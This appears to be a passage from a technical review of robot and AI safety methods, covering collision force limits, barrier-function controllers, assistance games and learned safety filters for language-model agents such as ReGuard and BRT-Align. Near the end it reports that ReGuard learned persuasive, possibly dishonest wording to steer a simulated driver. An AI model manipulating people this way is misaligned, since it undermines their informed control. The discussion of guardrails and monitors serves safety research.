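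*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) used 2,250 further collisions to test a padded cover that can also detect contact. On the UR10e, the padding alone reduced the force by about 40% in free impacts but by only 6% in clamping impacts. When the cover triggered an emergency stop, the peak clamping force fell by 56%. The arm stopped in place and kept pressing on the gauge, though with less than 140 N.

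They also inferred the robot's mass from the recorded forces. In some slow collisions, the result was 60 kg, although a calculation from the arm's pose gave 12.5 kg. They suggest that the robot's controller may account for part of the difference, which is plausible because the motors may keep pushing until the robot has detected the collision.

### One collision, two speed limits

Some collisions fit neither of the specification's categories. For example, a robot may trap a hand against a table but detect the contact and withdraw within a few hundredths of a second. Kirschner and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 defines transient contact by both its short duration and the body part's freedom to recoil. This collision is short enough, but the hand cannot recoil.

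An integrator who considers only the duration of contact can use the free hand's mass of 0.6 kg. Kirschner and colleagues calculate that this gives the UR10e a speed limit of 1.25 m/s. If the integrator treats the hand as immovable, the limit drops to 0.28 m/s, even though the permitted force is still 280 N.

They tested the readings on four commercial robots with a force gauge. They did not try the higher speeds on the hand because they expected the force to exceed the gauge's 500 N range. The lower speeds should have kept the force to 280 N, but they measured between 228 and 427 N, and five of the eight results exceeded the limit. Calculating the robot's mass more exactly did not solve the problem. For one robot, it raised the permitted speed from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s, and the measured forces were 347 and 413 N. The formula also omits the robot's sensitivity to contact and its braking distance,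 both of which affect the force.

Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification's treatment of clamping more directly, because it halves the permitted force but does not change the mass of the body part. If an integrator puts 140 N and a free hand's 0.6 kg into the formula, the limit is 0.67 m/s. For a trapped hand, the same model predicts a force of about 710 N at that speed, five times the limit. They recommend treating the body part as immovable whenever clamping is possible.

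### The price of caution

Zanella and colleagues also calculated how much worst-case assumptions lower a robot's speed limit, using a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. In their baseline case, the integrator knows which body part the robot might hit, that the body part can recoil, and what the arm's effective mass is in each pose. They then assumed that clamping was always possible and used the specification's simple mass estimate. The speed limit fell to 47% of the baseline for the face, 27% for the chest and 14% for the hand. It fell most for the hand because the hand is light and benefits most from recoil.

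Without sensors that track people, the integrator must assume the robot might hit the face. The speed limit is then about 0.10 m/s everywhere, or 5% of the baseline for a hand. The baseline speeds for the hand, about 2.2 m/s on average, are higher than a 280 N limit would allow, but the 14% figure does not depend on the choice of force limit.

These results seem to favour more detailed limits. The argument for simple limits is that an integrator must be able to check them in a factory. A gauge with a spring and a pressure film gives readings that both a company and an inspector can reproduce, but a full model of the body and the robot would need data that manufacturers often do not publish. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable masses from the manufacturer for only one of their four robots.

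Behrens and Zimmermann faced the same trade-off when they designed new gauges. Real tissue is soft at first and then stiffens, but a layer soft enough to imitate this would wrinkle the pressure film and spoil the reading. They therefore ignored the soft phase and grouped the body parts so that they needed at most five commercially available springs. This errs on the side of safety, because a stiffer gauge records higher forces.

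Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes of testing to find a safe speed for one position and one body part, and they estimate more than five hours for three contact points and two body parts. Integrators must repeat the work whenever the installation changes. Kirschner and colleagues suggest starting from maps of previously measured forces. Svarny and colleagues' fitted model serves this purpose and needed measurements at only 27 combinations of position and speed. For the UR10e, it underestimated the force by at most 4%.

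### Controllers that enforce the limits

Engineers usually program a fixed speed limit into the robot, but a controller can instead adjust the limit as people move around. Benzi and colleagues do this with an *energy tank*, a number in the software that records how much energy the motors may still give the robot. Speeding up draws energy from the tank, and braking returns it. The tank starts with E_max minus the robot's initial kinetic energy, plus a small reserve that it must keep. If a command would use up the reserve, the controller weakens the command without changing its direction. The robot's kinetic energy therefore never exceeds E_max while it moves freely.

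If a person pushes the robot, the robot gains energy that did not come from the tank, so the controller adds damping to remove any excess. It also changes E_max according to which part of the person's body is closest. The method does not require an exact model of the arm's mass, which is often unavailable. Benzi and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

Zanella and colleagues object that capping the robot's whole kinetic energy at E_max treats every body part as clamped. For the free hand in the example, E_max is 0.52 J, but a 15 kg robot moving at the permitted 1.35 m/s has 13.6 J of kinetic energy. That speed is permitted because most of the energy never enters the tissue. The tank suits clamping, but it would limit this robot to 0.26 m/s, about a fifth of the speed allowed for a free impact.

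Barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach the edge of its safe set, can also enforce the contact speed limit. In 2020, Ferraguti and colleagues published a controller that does this. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to speed and separation monitoring. Its controller enforces a minimum distance from people but does not limit contact forces.

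The method continually predicts how close the robot and the person would come if the robot began to brake, and its barrier function is that distance minus 25 cm. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, whereas the standard method it was compared with assumes the person always approaches at 1.6 m/s. The robot may slow down or move slightly off its path to keep its distance.

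In a simulation of just over four hours that used recorded human movements, the robot completed 789 rounds of a pick-and-place task, compared with 41 under the standard method. It reached 93% of the points on its path, while the standard method reached all of them. A simpler version of the controller completed 994 rounds but reached only 63% of the points because it made such wide detours.

As with the measured speeds in the previous section, much of this gain comes from a less cautious assumption about people, here that their acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. In tests on a real UR10e, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the robot was still moving towards the person. The robot then braked or backed away, but its motors could not reverse it immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety distance to allow for this, which would reduce the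 speed gain.

Neither controller is a certified safety system, because a proof about the control equations does not show that the sensors, computer and brakes meet the standard's reliability requirements. Parma and colleagues ran their optimisation in Python on a desktop processor and did not test the system against those requirements. An integrator who used an energy tank for power and force limiting would still have to measure the contact forces on the finished installation.

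## Hard constraints compared with learned objectives

Energy tanks, shields and barrier functions enforce limits that an engineer chose beforehand. Another tradition in human-robot interaction assumes that nobody can specify in advance everything people want. The robot infers people's preferences from their demonstrations, corrections or choices, and then tries to satisfy them as fully as possible. Safety is one of these preferences, and the robot weighs it against speed, comfort and cost.

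### Inferring what people want

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng developed around 2000, looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. For example, a person steering the parcel cart by remote control might be able to save 10 seconds by cutting a blind corner. If she cuts it when the chance of a collision is 0.001, a collision must matter less to her than 10,000 seconds of delay. If she goes the long way round when the chance is 0.003, it must matter more than about 3,300 seconds. Together, the two choices narrow the range to between about 3,300 and 10,000 seconds.

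People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers often assume that a person in state x chooses action u with probability proportional to

exp(β Q(x, u)),

where Q(x, u) is the value of the action to that person and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If one of two routes is worth 5 seconds more than the other, she takes it 62% of the time at β = 0.1 per second and 99% of the time at β = 1.

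*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to give robots their goals. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning may learn to seek coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring her coffee. Having the robot maximise the person's reward easily fixes this. The harder problem is that the method assumes the person acts as efficiently as she would alone, which is often a poor way to teach.

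"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the human knows θ, the numbers that describe what she wants. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches her. Because teaching and learning raise the shared reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though the rules require neither.

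In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. If the human were working alone, her best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that treats this as an expert's demonstration learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it initially considered all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, its estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

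Solving such games takes heavy computation, because the robot must plan for everything it might learn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation exponentially and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. But studies still used fewer than 20 possible goals until, in *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses were wrong and lowered its reward. Their method trains a network to predict the goal and the human's next actions, then plans with these predictions.

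Participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. When a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the others like them.

Laidlaw and colleagues present the assistance game as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters can be fooled, but the reward in the game depends on what the person actually wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to language-model assistants that can ask clarifying questions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games that guarantee the players' total reward approaches at least a fixed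 fraction of the best possible.

### One shortcut, three rules

Suppose a shortcut saves a robot 10 seconds but has a 0.001 chance of causing a collision. The robot has learned that people consider a collision as bad as a delay of 5,000 seconds. The three rules below lead to different decisions.

| Rule | Test | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the learned objective | Expected loss is 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 seconds, less than the 10 saved | Take the shortcut | A collision penalty above 10,000 seconds |
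| Robust constraint | A disturbance within the bounds could cause a collision | Forbid the shortcut | Bounds that exclude this disturbance |
| Chance constraint at 0.01 | 0.001 is below the limit | Allow the shortcut | A limit below 0.001 |

Neither constraint depends on the 10 seconds saved. If the shortcut saved an hour, the robust constraint would still forbid it. An optimiser would take the shortcut even with a penalty of a million seconds, because the expected loss would be only 1,000 seconds, against 3,600 saved. No finite penalty can reproduce a robust constraint, since a large enough saving always outweighs the penalty.

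Like the optimiser, the chance constraint accepts a small risk, so the two are more alike than the word "constraint" suggests. If the constraint applies to each trip separately, that risk adds up over many trips, as with the per-step limits in earlier sections.

A robot that is unsure of the penalty may be more careful. If it assigns a 10% chance to a true penalty of 100,000 seconds and a 90% chance to 5,000 seconds, the average penalty is 14,500 seconds. The expected loss is then 14.5 seconds, so the robot takes the longer route. Assistance games rely on this effect, but it disappears if the robot becomes confident of the wrong value.

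### What constraints protect against

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example of such misplaced confidence. A human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and the robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer which of two shapes the human wants. Two blocks are already in place, and each has one turn left. For shape A, the human's next block must go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

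Suppose the human wants A, but the robot starts with only a 30% belief in A. She places her block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35) = 46%. B is still more probable, so the robot puts the last block on top, which completes B. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and also completed B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, it will build the wrong shape whatever she does.

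A filter that keeps the robot's arm away from her hands would work equally well whichever shape the robot was trying to build, so its protection does not depend on the robot having learned her wishes correctly. It would not make the robot build the right shape. The proofs in earlier sections also hold for any task policy, including one that maximises a badly learned objective.

Supporters of learned objectives can reply that a better learner solves the problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac themselves propose a robot that expects people to choose informative actions. Someone who wanted B would put her block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side indicates A. Other researchers object that such a robot may go wrong when people are not trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over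 the result.

How well the learner performs depends on its model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players and found that those based on near-optimal play predicted real people's actions much worse than those trained on recordings. A filter also needs assumptions about people, but it only has to bound what they might do, which is easier than explaining why they do it.

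Constraints are also easier to audit. An inspector can check the ISO limit of 140 N for a clamped hand with a force gauge, while a network that balances speed against discomfort may contain no single number to check. The audit shows only that the robot stays within the limit, and the limit may be wrong, as the pain experiments suggested for several parts of the body. Constraints lose some of this advantage when the filter is a neural network.

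### What a failure set leaves out

Someone has to define the failure set. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. This rule is easy to state but hard to write as a function of the vehicle's sensor measurements. Qadri and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of writing a good reward, which led researchers to learn objectives.

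A mistake in the reward can distort every decision, because the robot looks for ways to score highly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook's example of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt, which keeps dumping the dirt and picking it up again. If the failure set omits a harm, the filter does nothing to prevent it, but the robot's other protections remain intact. Engineers can also learn the failure set from labelled examples, as they did for the spilled sweets.

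Some harms do not correspond to any set of states that a machine can observe. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) mentions a chatbot that makes a racist remark and cannot detect its effect on the user. Other harms depend on the sequence of events. A person would object to a robot following them down a corridor, even though each of the robot's positions may be acceptable on its own. An engineer can handle this by adding recent history to the state, as shields do, but this makes the safe set harder to compute.

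Hard limits are a poor fit for matters of degree, such as personal space. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a simulated factory robot that tried to stay 1.2 m from pedestrians. With ten people in the scene, it came closer than that less than 1% of the time, and never much closer than a metre. At more than twice that density, there was often no path that stayed 1.2 m from everyone, so the robot passed closer to people to keep moving, where a strict limit would have stopped it. People accept some crowding in a busy place, so personal space seems better suited to the objective, with a hard limit only on collisions.

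Even a complete list of harms would not specify what the robot should do. Safety filters leave that to the task policy, which can use a learned objective. The Minecraft assistant helped by inferring a goal, which safety filters do not do.

### The freezing robot

A more practical objection is that a safe robot may be unable to move. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) defines the *freezing robot problem*, in which the planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe once the surroundings become complicated enough, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. A person walking at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 3.2 m after two seconds, an area of 32 square metres. A few people can therefore block a whole room if the robot has to allow for everything they might do.

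Better predictions alone do not solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot could predict exactly where everyone was about to walk and still find no gap. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a robot that does not account for this will keep taking evasive action.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, an earlier report of the same experiments by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes how they tested this in a university cafeteria. Over about three months, a wheeled robot completed 488 runs of 6 m through the lunchtime crowd. Their planner predicted the paths of the robot and the people jointly, assuming that everyone would help to avoid collisions. According to the 2015 paper, the best version did about as well as a human operator at densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A more cautious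 planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot during every run, and Trautman and colleagues think the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd. They had also given the robot a torso-like shape and a sun hat, because people had not noticed it in a dense crowd. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) adds that many later demonstrations report no tests at crowd densities the robot had not trained for.

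Assuming that people will make room also weakens the guarantee, which then holds only if they do. *TASC* (2026), which still lists freezing among the problems of crowd navigation, notes that pedestrians do not reliably cooperate and that a widely used method that relies on their cooperation fails when they don't. A robot can plan its route on the assumption that people will cooperate and keep a filter that stops it if nobody moves aside. Stopping is usually an acceptable fallback for an industrial arm, but a robot that stops in a busy corridor gets in people's way.

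Some freezing comes from a badly shaped constraint. In *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026), a four-legged robot had to keep 0.8 m from every obstacle, which closed off all the narrow passages. The robot walked through after the researchers replaced this circular boundary with an ellipse around its body that extended 0.9 m lengthways and 0.45 m sideways.

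### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Hard constraints and learned objectives can be combined. In the simplest form, the robot pursues an objective under a separate limit on risk. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this approach to train a robot to reach its goal efficiently among pedestrians.

Robots can also learn the constraint itself from people. *Inverse constraint learning* takes the reward as given and looks for behaviour that would have earned more than the demonstrator's. If a driver could have saved time by cutting across a patch of ground but always went round it, the algorithm infers that the patch is forbidden. It could infer the same thing if the driver avoided the patch out of habit.

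Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe two main families of methods for learning constraints. One uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal path must satisfy. It needs few demonstrations, but usually requires exact equations of motion and a known form for the constraint. The other uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need the equations or the form, but it typically has to explore and may violate the constraint while learning it. Zhang and colleagues instead learn a model of the robot's motion from safe demonstrations. They use it to simulate nearby paths that would have earned more reward, and treat those paths as examples of what the constraint probably forbids. In simulation, their method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data.

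Demonstrations may also miss parts of the constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method for requesting informative demonstrations and reports tests of it on a real robot arm.

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, these methods recover the backward reachable tube, which includes the states from which failure is unavoidable as well as the failure set itself. A competent driver avoids hitting a tree and also avoids any state from which she must hit it. Safe demonstrations contain neither kind of state, so they cannot show the boundary between the two.

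Suppose the demonstrator's cart brakes at 2 m/s². At 2 m/s, it is never less than 1 m from the wall, so the algorithm learns to forbid being any closer at that speed. A cart that brakes at 4 m/s² needs only 0.5 m to stop, so the learned constraint would make it too cautious. A cart that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m and would crash if it waited until the learned boundary to brake.

Qadri and colleagues confirmed the effect with two simulated cars, one more agile than the other, avoiding the same round obstacle. Using about 200 demonstrations from each car, the algorithm learned a larger forbidden region for the less agile one. They suggest collecting demonstrations from machines that handle differently and treating a state as forbidden only if all the learned constraints forbid it.

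The tube is exactly what a filter on the same robot requires. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a barrier filter built this way.

### When a person stops fitting the model

A learned model of human goals can also help a filter or planner predict where people will go. A person walking to a door will probably take the direct route, so the robot doesn't have to keep clear of the whole room. Relying on this prediction is dangerous if she is going somewhere else.

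In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a robot measure how well its model predicted a person's movements. They used the formula exp(βQ) from inverse reinforcement learning but interpreted β as the robot's confidence in its model instead of the person's rationality. The robot keeps probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them with each step the person takes.

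Suppose β can take only two values, and the robot assigns them equal probability. A sideways step has a 1% chance under the high β and a 20% chance under the low β. After one sideways step, the probability of the low β rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. The robot's predictions then spread out in all directions, and the robot keeps further away from the person. When the person behaves as expected again, the predictions narrow.

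The planner rejects any point on the robot's path where the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1%. It also uses the FaSTrack method, described in the section on reachability, to allow for the farthest the real robot could stray from its plan. The protection is therefore worst-case for the robot's own motion but only probabilistic for the person's. To save time, the planner uses the highest collision probability at any single moment instead of the probability for the whole path. This can underestimate the risk, so the planner compensates by replanning continually.

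Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking and replayed their paths around a simulated quadrotor. In one test, the walkers went round a coffee spill the robot did not know about. A robot that adjusted its confidence in its model of the walkers kept a safer distance than robots with fixed high or fixed low confidence, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, adjusting the confidence made little difference.

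The robot detects a mismatch only after the person does something unexpected, which may be too late at close range. The model also assumes that people ignore the robot, so it cannot use the cooperation that the cafeteria robot relied on.

### Bajcsy and Fisac's human-AI filter

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac propose combining the two approaches. They would put people's *values* in the objective and use hard constraints to protect their *needs*, whose violation could cause unacceptable and often irreparable damage.

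They argue that control engineers and AI researchers have complementary strengths. Engineers can calculate how present actions limit future safety, but they rely on hand-built descriptions of the state and rigid, often very pessimistic models of people. AI researchers have general models of language and behaviour, but their usual safety methods judge outputs without calculating where an interaction may lead. For example, a chatbot might tell a child who wants to cook something to fetch a bowl. The advice is harmless, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that looked ahead would change the advice to "a microwave-safe bowl".

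To make this calculation possible, they describe the interaction as a pursuit game like Isaacs's. The state z is the AI's internal representation of the situation, such as a network's encoding of the conversation so far. The AI chooses an output u, and an imaginary adversary chooses the person's response h from a set H(z) of responses the AI should be prepared for. In the notation of the earlier sections, the safety value is

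V(z) = max_u min_h min{ g(z), E[V(z′)] },

where z′ is the next internal state and E averages over what the AI might observe. This average makes the equation less strict than the Isaacs recursion, because V can be positive even if some unlikely observation would lead to failure.

The set H(z) is part of the operational design domain. If it contains everything a person could do, the AI may be unable to act, like the freezing robot. Designers could exclude reckless acts, such as microwaving metal despite knowing the danger, but the guarantee would then not cover those acts.

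Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for the failure set. Designers can write general rules, and users can state personal needs, such as a severe allergy. The AI can also infer a user's unstated needs from their behaviour. Finally, developers can draw on a language model's common sense by asking it whether a situation is dangerous. In Bajcsy and Fisac's test, GPT-4 recognised a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard.

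The filter has the usual monitor, fallback policy and intervention rule. If the monitor accepts the starting state and correctly predicts whether the fallback will work, the AI provably never enters its failure set, whatever its task policy does, as long as people's responses stay within H(z). But the failure set contains only situations that the AI itself recognises as failures, so the proof does not cover harm that the AI fails to notice, such as a remark that hurts someone.

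Bajcsy and Fisac expect filters built from learned components to provide only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, so rare catastrophes would remain possible. They also warn that a system able to predict people's responses many steps ahead could manipulate them. Their paper proposes an approach but does not implement it. Researchers have since tested filters on language-model agents, as the next section describes.

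## Learned filters for language-model agents

Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal left open whether anyone could compute a safety filter for a system that reads and writes text. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of roboticists published working versions. ReGuard protects *agents*, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button, and reads the results as text. BRT-Align is meant to predict and prevent an offensive answer while a language model is still writing it.

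Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour by training it. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue that training is not enough, because developers cannot list every user, task and environment in advance. They conclude that something must also check and correct the model while it runs.

### When refusing is unsafe

Developers call a filter around a language model a *guardrail*. Most guardrails classify each output and block the unacceptable ones. This works for a request for bomb-making instructions, because refusing causes no harm. But Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), who introduced ReGuard in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that inaction can be dangerous. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and refuses to answer, the car hits it.

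A guardrail that only blocks actions has a monitor, but its fallback policy is to do nothing, which is safe for a parked cart but not for one already rolling towards a wall.

Blocking can also leave the task unfinished. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail denied actions that broke a policy. Agents that found a permitted alternative after a denial solved about three-quarters of their tasks, compared with about 35% for those that didn't. Part of the gap may arise because permitted alternatives are easier to find in easier tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guardrail that can refuse a task or tell the agent to revise its plan.

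### A safety filter that reads text

ReGuard defines failure by what happens in the world, not by the words the agent writes. Its two main tests fit the terms of the earlier sections as follows:

| | Driving | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| State | The car's position and heading, described in text | The contents of the shopping cart, listed on a web page |
| Action | A letter that stands for left, straight or right | The number of the page element to click |
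| Failure set | Hitting an obstacle or leaving the track | A total above the $50 budget |
| Margin | Distance to the nearest obstacle or track edge | Budget minus total |

The filter never receives the true state. It works from a latent state, its own encoding of the text it has read.

ReGuard is itself a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion parameters. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and scores every possible next token. Normally, a higher score makes a token more likely. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator, with the discounted equation from the section on learned filters, to retrain the model so that each token's score instead estimates the safety value of choosing it.

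In the driving test, each of the three letters therefore receives a safety value. The monitor checks whether the value of the agent's chosen letter is positive. If it isn't, the fallback policy substitutes the letter with the highest value. Training on text took 66 hours on one graphics card, compared with one hour for a network that received the car's true position and heading.

Longer answers are harder, because the model can choose from about 128,000 tokens and may learn to write gibberish that scores well. Developers usually prevent this by penalising departures from the original model. Here, the penalty would shift the scores, so a negative score would no longer mean "unsafe". Pandya and colleagues instead allowed only tokens to which the original model gave a reasonably high probability.

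### Why the monitor must look further than one step

An action's safety depends on what the fallback can do afterwards. ReGuard trains the monitor and the fallback together, so the monitor's safety assessments reflect the recovery manoeuvres the fallback is learning.

The driving test shows the problem with a monitor that checks only one step ahead. The car moves at a constant 10 m/s, cannot stop, and has a turning radius of 12 m. The agent chooses a direction every half second, so each choice commits the car to 5 m of travel. If the car is heading straight for the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 10 m, then by geometry it must start turning at least 8.4 m from the obstacle's edge to avoid hitting it.

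At 12 m from the edge, the car can still turn away. If the agent chooses to go straight, the car will be 7 m from the edge, where a crash is unavoidable. A monitor that only checks for a collision in the next half second allows this choice and the next one, which takes the car to 2 m, and raises the alarm only then. A monitor that estimates the safety value would reject the first choice.

Pandya and colleagues tested this with LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail. They retrained it on 200,000 driving examples, labelled by whether the next step ended in failure. It had no fallback, so they ended the simulation whenever it predicted a failure. This gave it the lowest failure rate, but its cars reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones.

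They then gave LlamaGuard a fallback that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it was in control from start to finish. The combination still did little better than no guardrail, because LlamaGuard raised the alarm too late for the fallback to help. This is good evidence that a monitor must look ahead, but it does not isolate the benefit of training the monitor and fallback together. That would require a comparison with a separately trained monitor that looks equally far ahead.

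### Driving and shopping results

In the main driving test, each fallback steered for the whole run. Training had also rewarded ReGuard for reaching the end of the track, so it could complete the course on its own. The results were as follows:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
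| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's performance was fairly close to that of the filter with access to the true state. The third row shows how much the training signal matters. When the same small model learned from the correct actions instead of another model's outputs, its success rate rose from 44.4% to 81.9%, higher than ReGuard's. But correct actions are available only if someone has already solved the safety problem.

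All the language models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones now outperform them. The comparison therefore does not show how well a current model would steer, or how well it would do with more inference time.

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its steering. It accepted 99% of the actions from which its fallback could keep the car safe, but rejected only 56% of those from which the fallback could not. GPT-5 rejected 92% of these dangerous actions but also 98% of the safe ones, which would make it useless as a filter.

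ReGuard's overconfidence probably came from the network's approximation error rather than from the discount, because Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues proved that the exact solution of the equation used for this test is conservative. Model predictive shielding could catch such mistakes.

In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. Refusing to act would again have failed, because the order would have stayed over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. ReGuard's small base model succeeded with five. With only eight carts, a difference of two is weak evidence that ReGuard improves on its base model.

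### One filter for several models

A robot's safety filter works with any task policy, and Pandya and colleagues tested whether the same is true for language-model agents. They used one ReGuard filter, without retraining, to protect three Llama models of different sizes in the driving test. With each model, the filter gave a higher success rate than the other guardrails. It doesn't need access to the agent's parameters, so a developer could in principle replace the agent and keep the filter. However, the test covered only one model family and one simulated car.

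In another test, ReGuard only gave advice, and a second language model played the driver. ReGuard received the correct steering action from the filter that sees the true state, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver. It gave advice only when the driver was about to do something its monitor classified as unsafe, which happened in 62% of steps. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%.

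A second simulated driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did the opposite. ReGuard's prompt described this habit, and ReGuard's advice stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. The success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that a filter able to predict people's responses could manipulate them. ReGuard's training rewards any wording that leads the driver to a safe outcome, whether or not it is honest.

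### Predicting offensive text

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) present BRT-Align, which treats text generation as a path through a space of states. The state is a list of numbers from inside the model that encodes the latest token and its context, and each new token changes it. They assume that the model always picks the most likely token, so the prompt determines the path.

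A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets defines the failure set by estimating the probability that a text is offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus this probability, so it is negative when the probability exceeds 0.5. A small neural network learns to predict the lowest margin that the rest of the answer will reach. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the filter either stops the model or steers it.

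To steer the model, the filter tries random changes to the state, up to a maximum size, and applies the one with the highest predicted safety value. The model then continues from the changed state. The model's parameters stay the same.

On Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98.5% of offensive answers and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones. Of two earlier methods, SaP, which encloses the safe states with flat boundaries, flagged almost all answers, and RE-Control, which steers with a learned reward, flagged almost none.

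BRT-Align would still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. About 10% of the model's answers to the test prompts were offensive. At that rate, in 1,000 answers, the monitor would flag about 98 offensive ones and wrongly flag about 225 others.

Karnik and Bansal report that the monitor anticipates offensive text by 7 to 10 tokens on average. Their table gives the position of the first alarm, around the 7th to 12th token of the answer depending on the model, but the length of the warning also depends on where the offensive words appear. A simpler version that learned only from each answer's final label raised the alarm later, by about 3 tokens on most models and 17 on one.

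### Steering results

The next table gives the share of inoffensive answers. The first two columns of results cover only prompts that led to offensive answers without steering, and the last two cover all prompts.

| Model | Selected prompts, better of SaP and RE-Control | Selected prompts, BRT-Align | All prompts, no steering | All prompts, BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
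| Llama2-7b | 48% | 73% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 69% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 54% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

BRT-Align clearly did better than the earlier methods on the selected prompts. The gains over all prompts are much smaller, mainly because most answers were already inoffensive without steering. But if steering had fixed 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive answers and left the others unchanged, 99.4% of answers would have been inoffensive instead of 98.3%. Steering may have made some inoffensive answers offensive, although the two sets of figures come from different runs and averages.

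The same classifier defined failure, trained the filter and scored the results, so an answer counts as safe if the classifier rates it inoffensive. One steered answer included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". On most of the models, steered answers to the selected prompts were also less closely related to the prompt than answers from the earlier methods.

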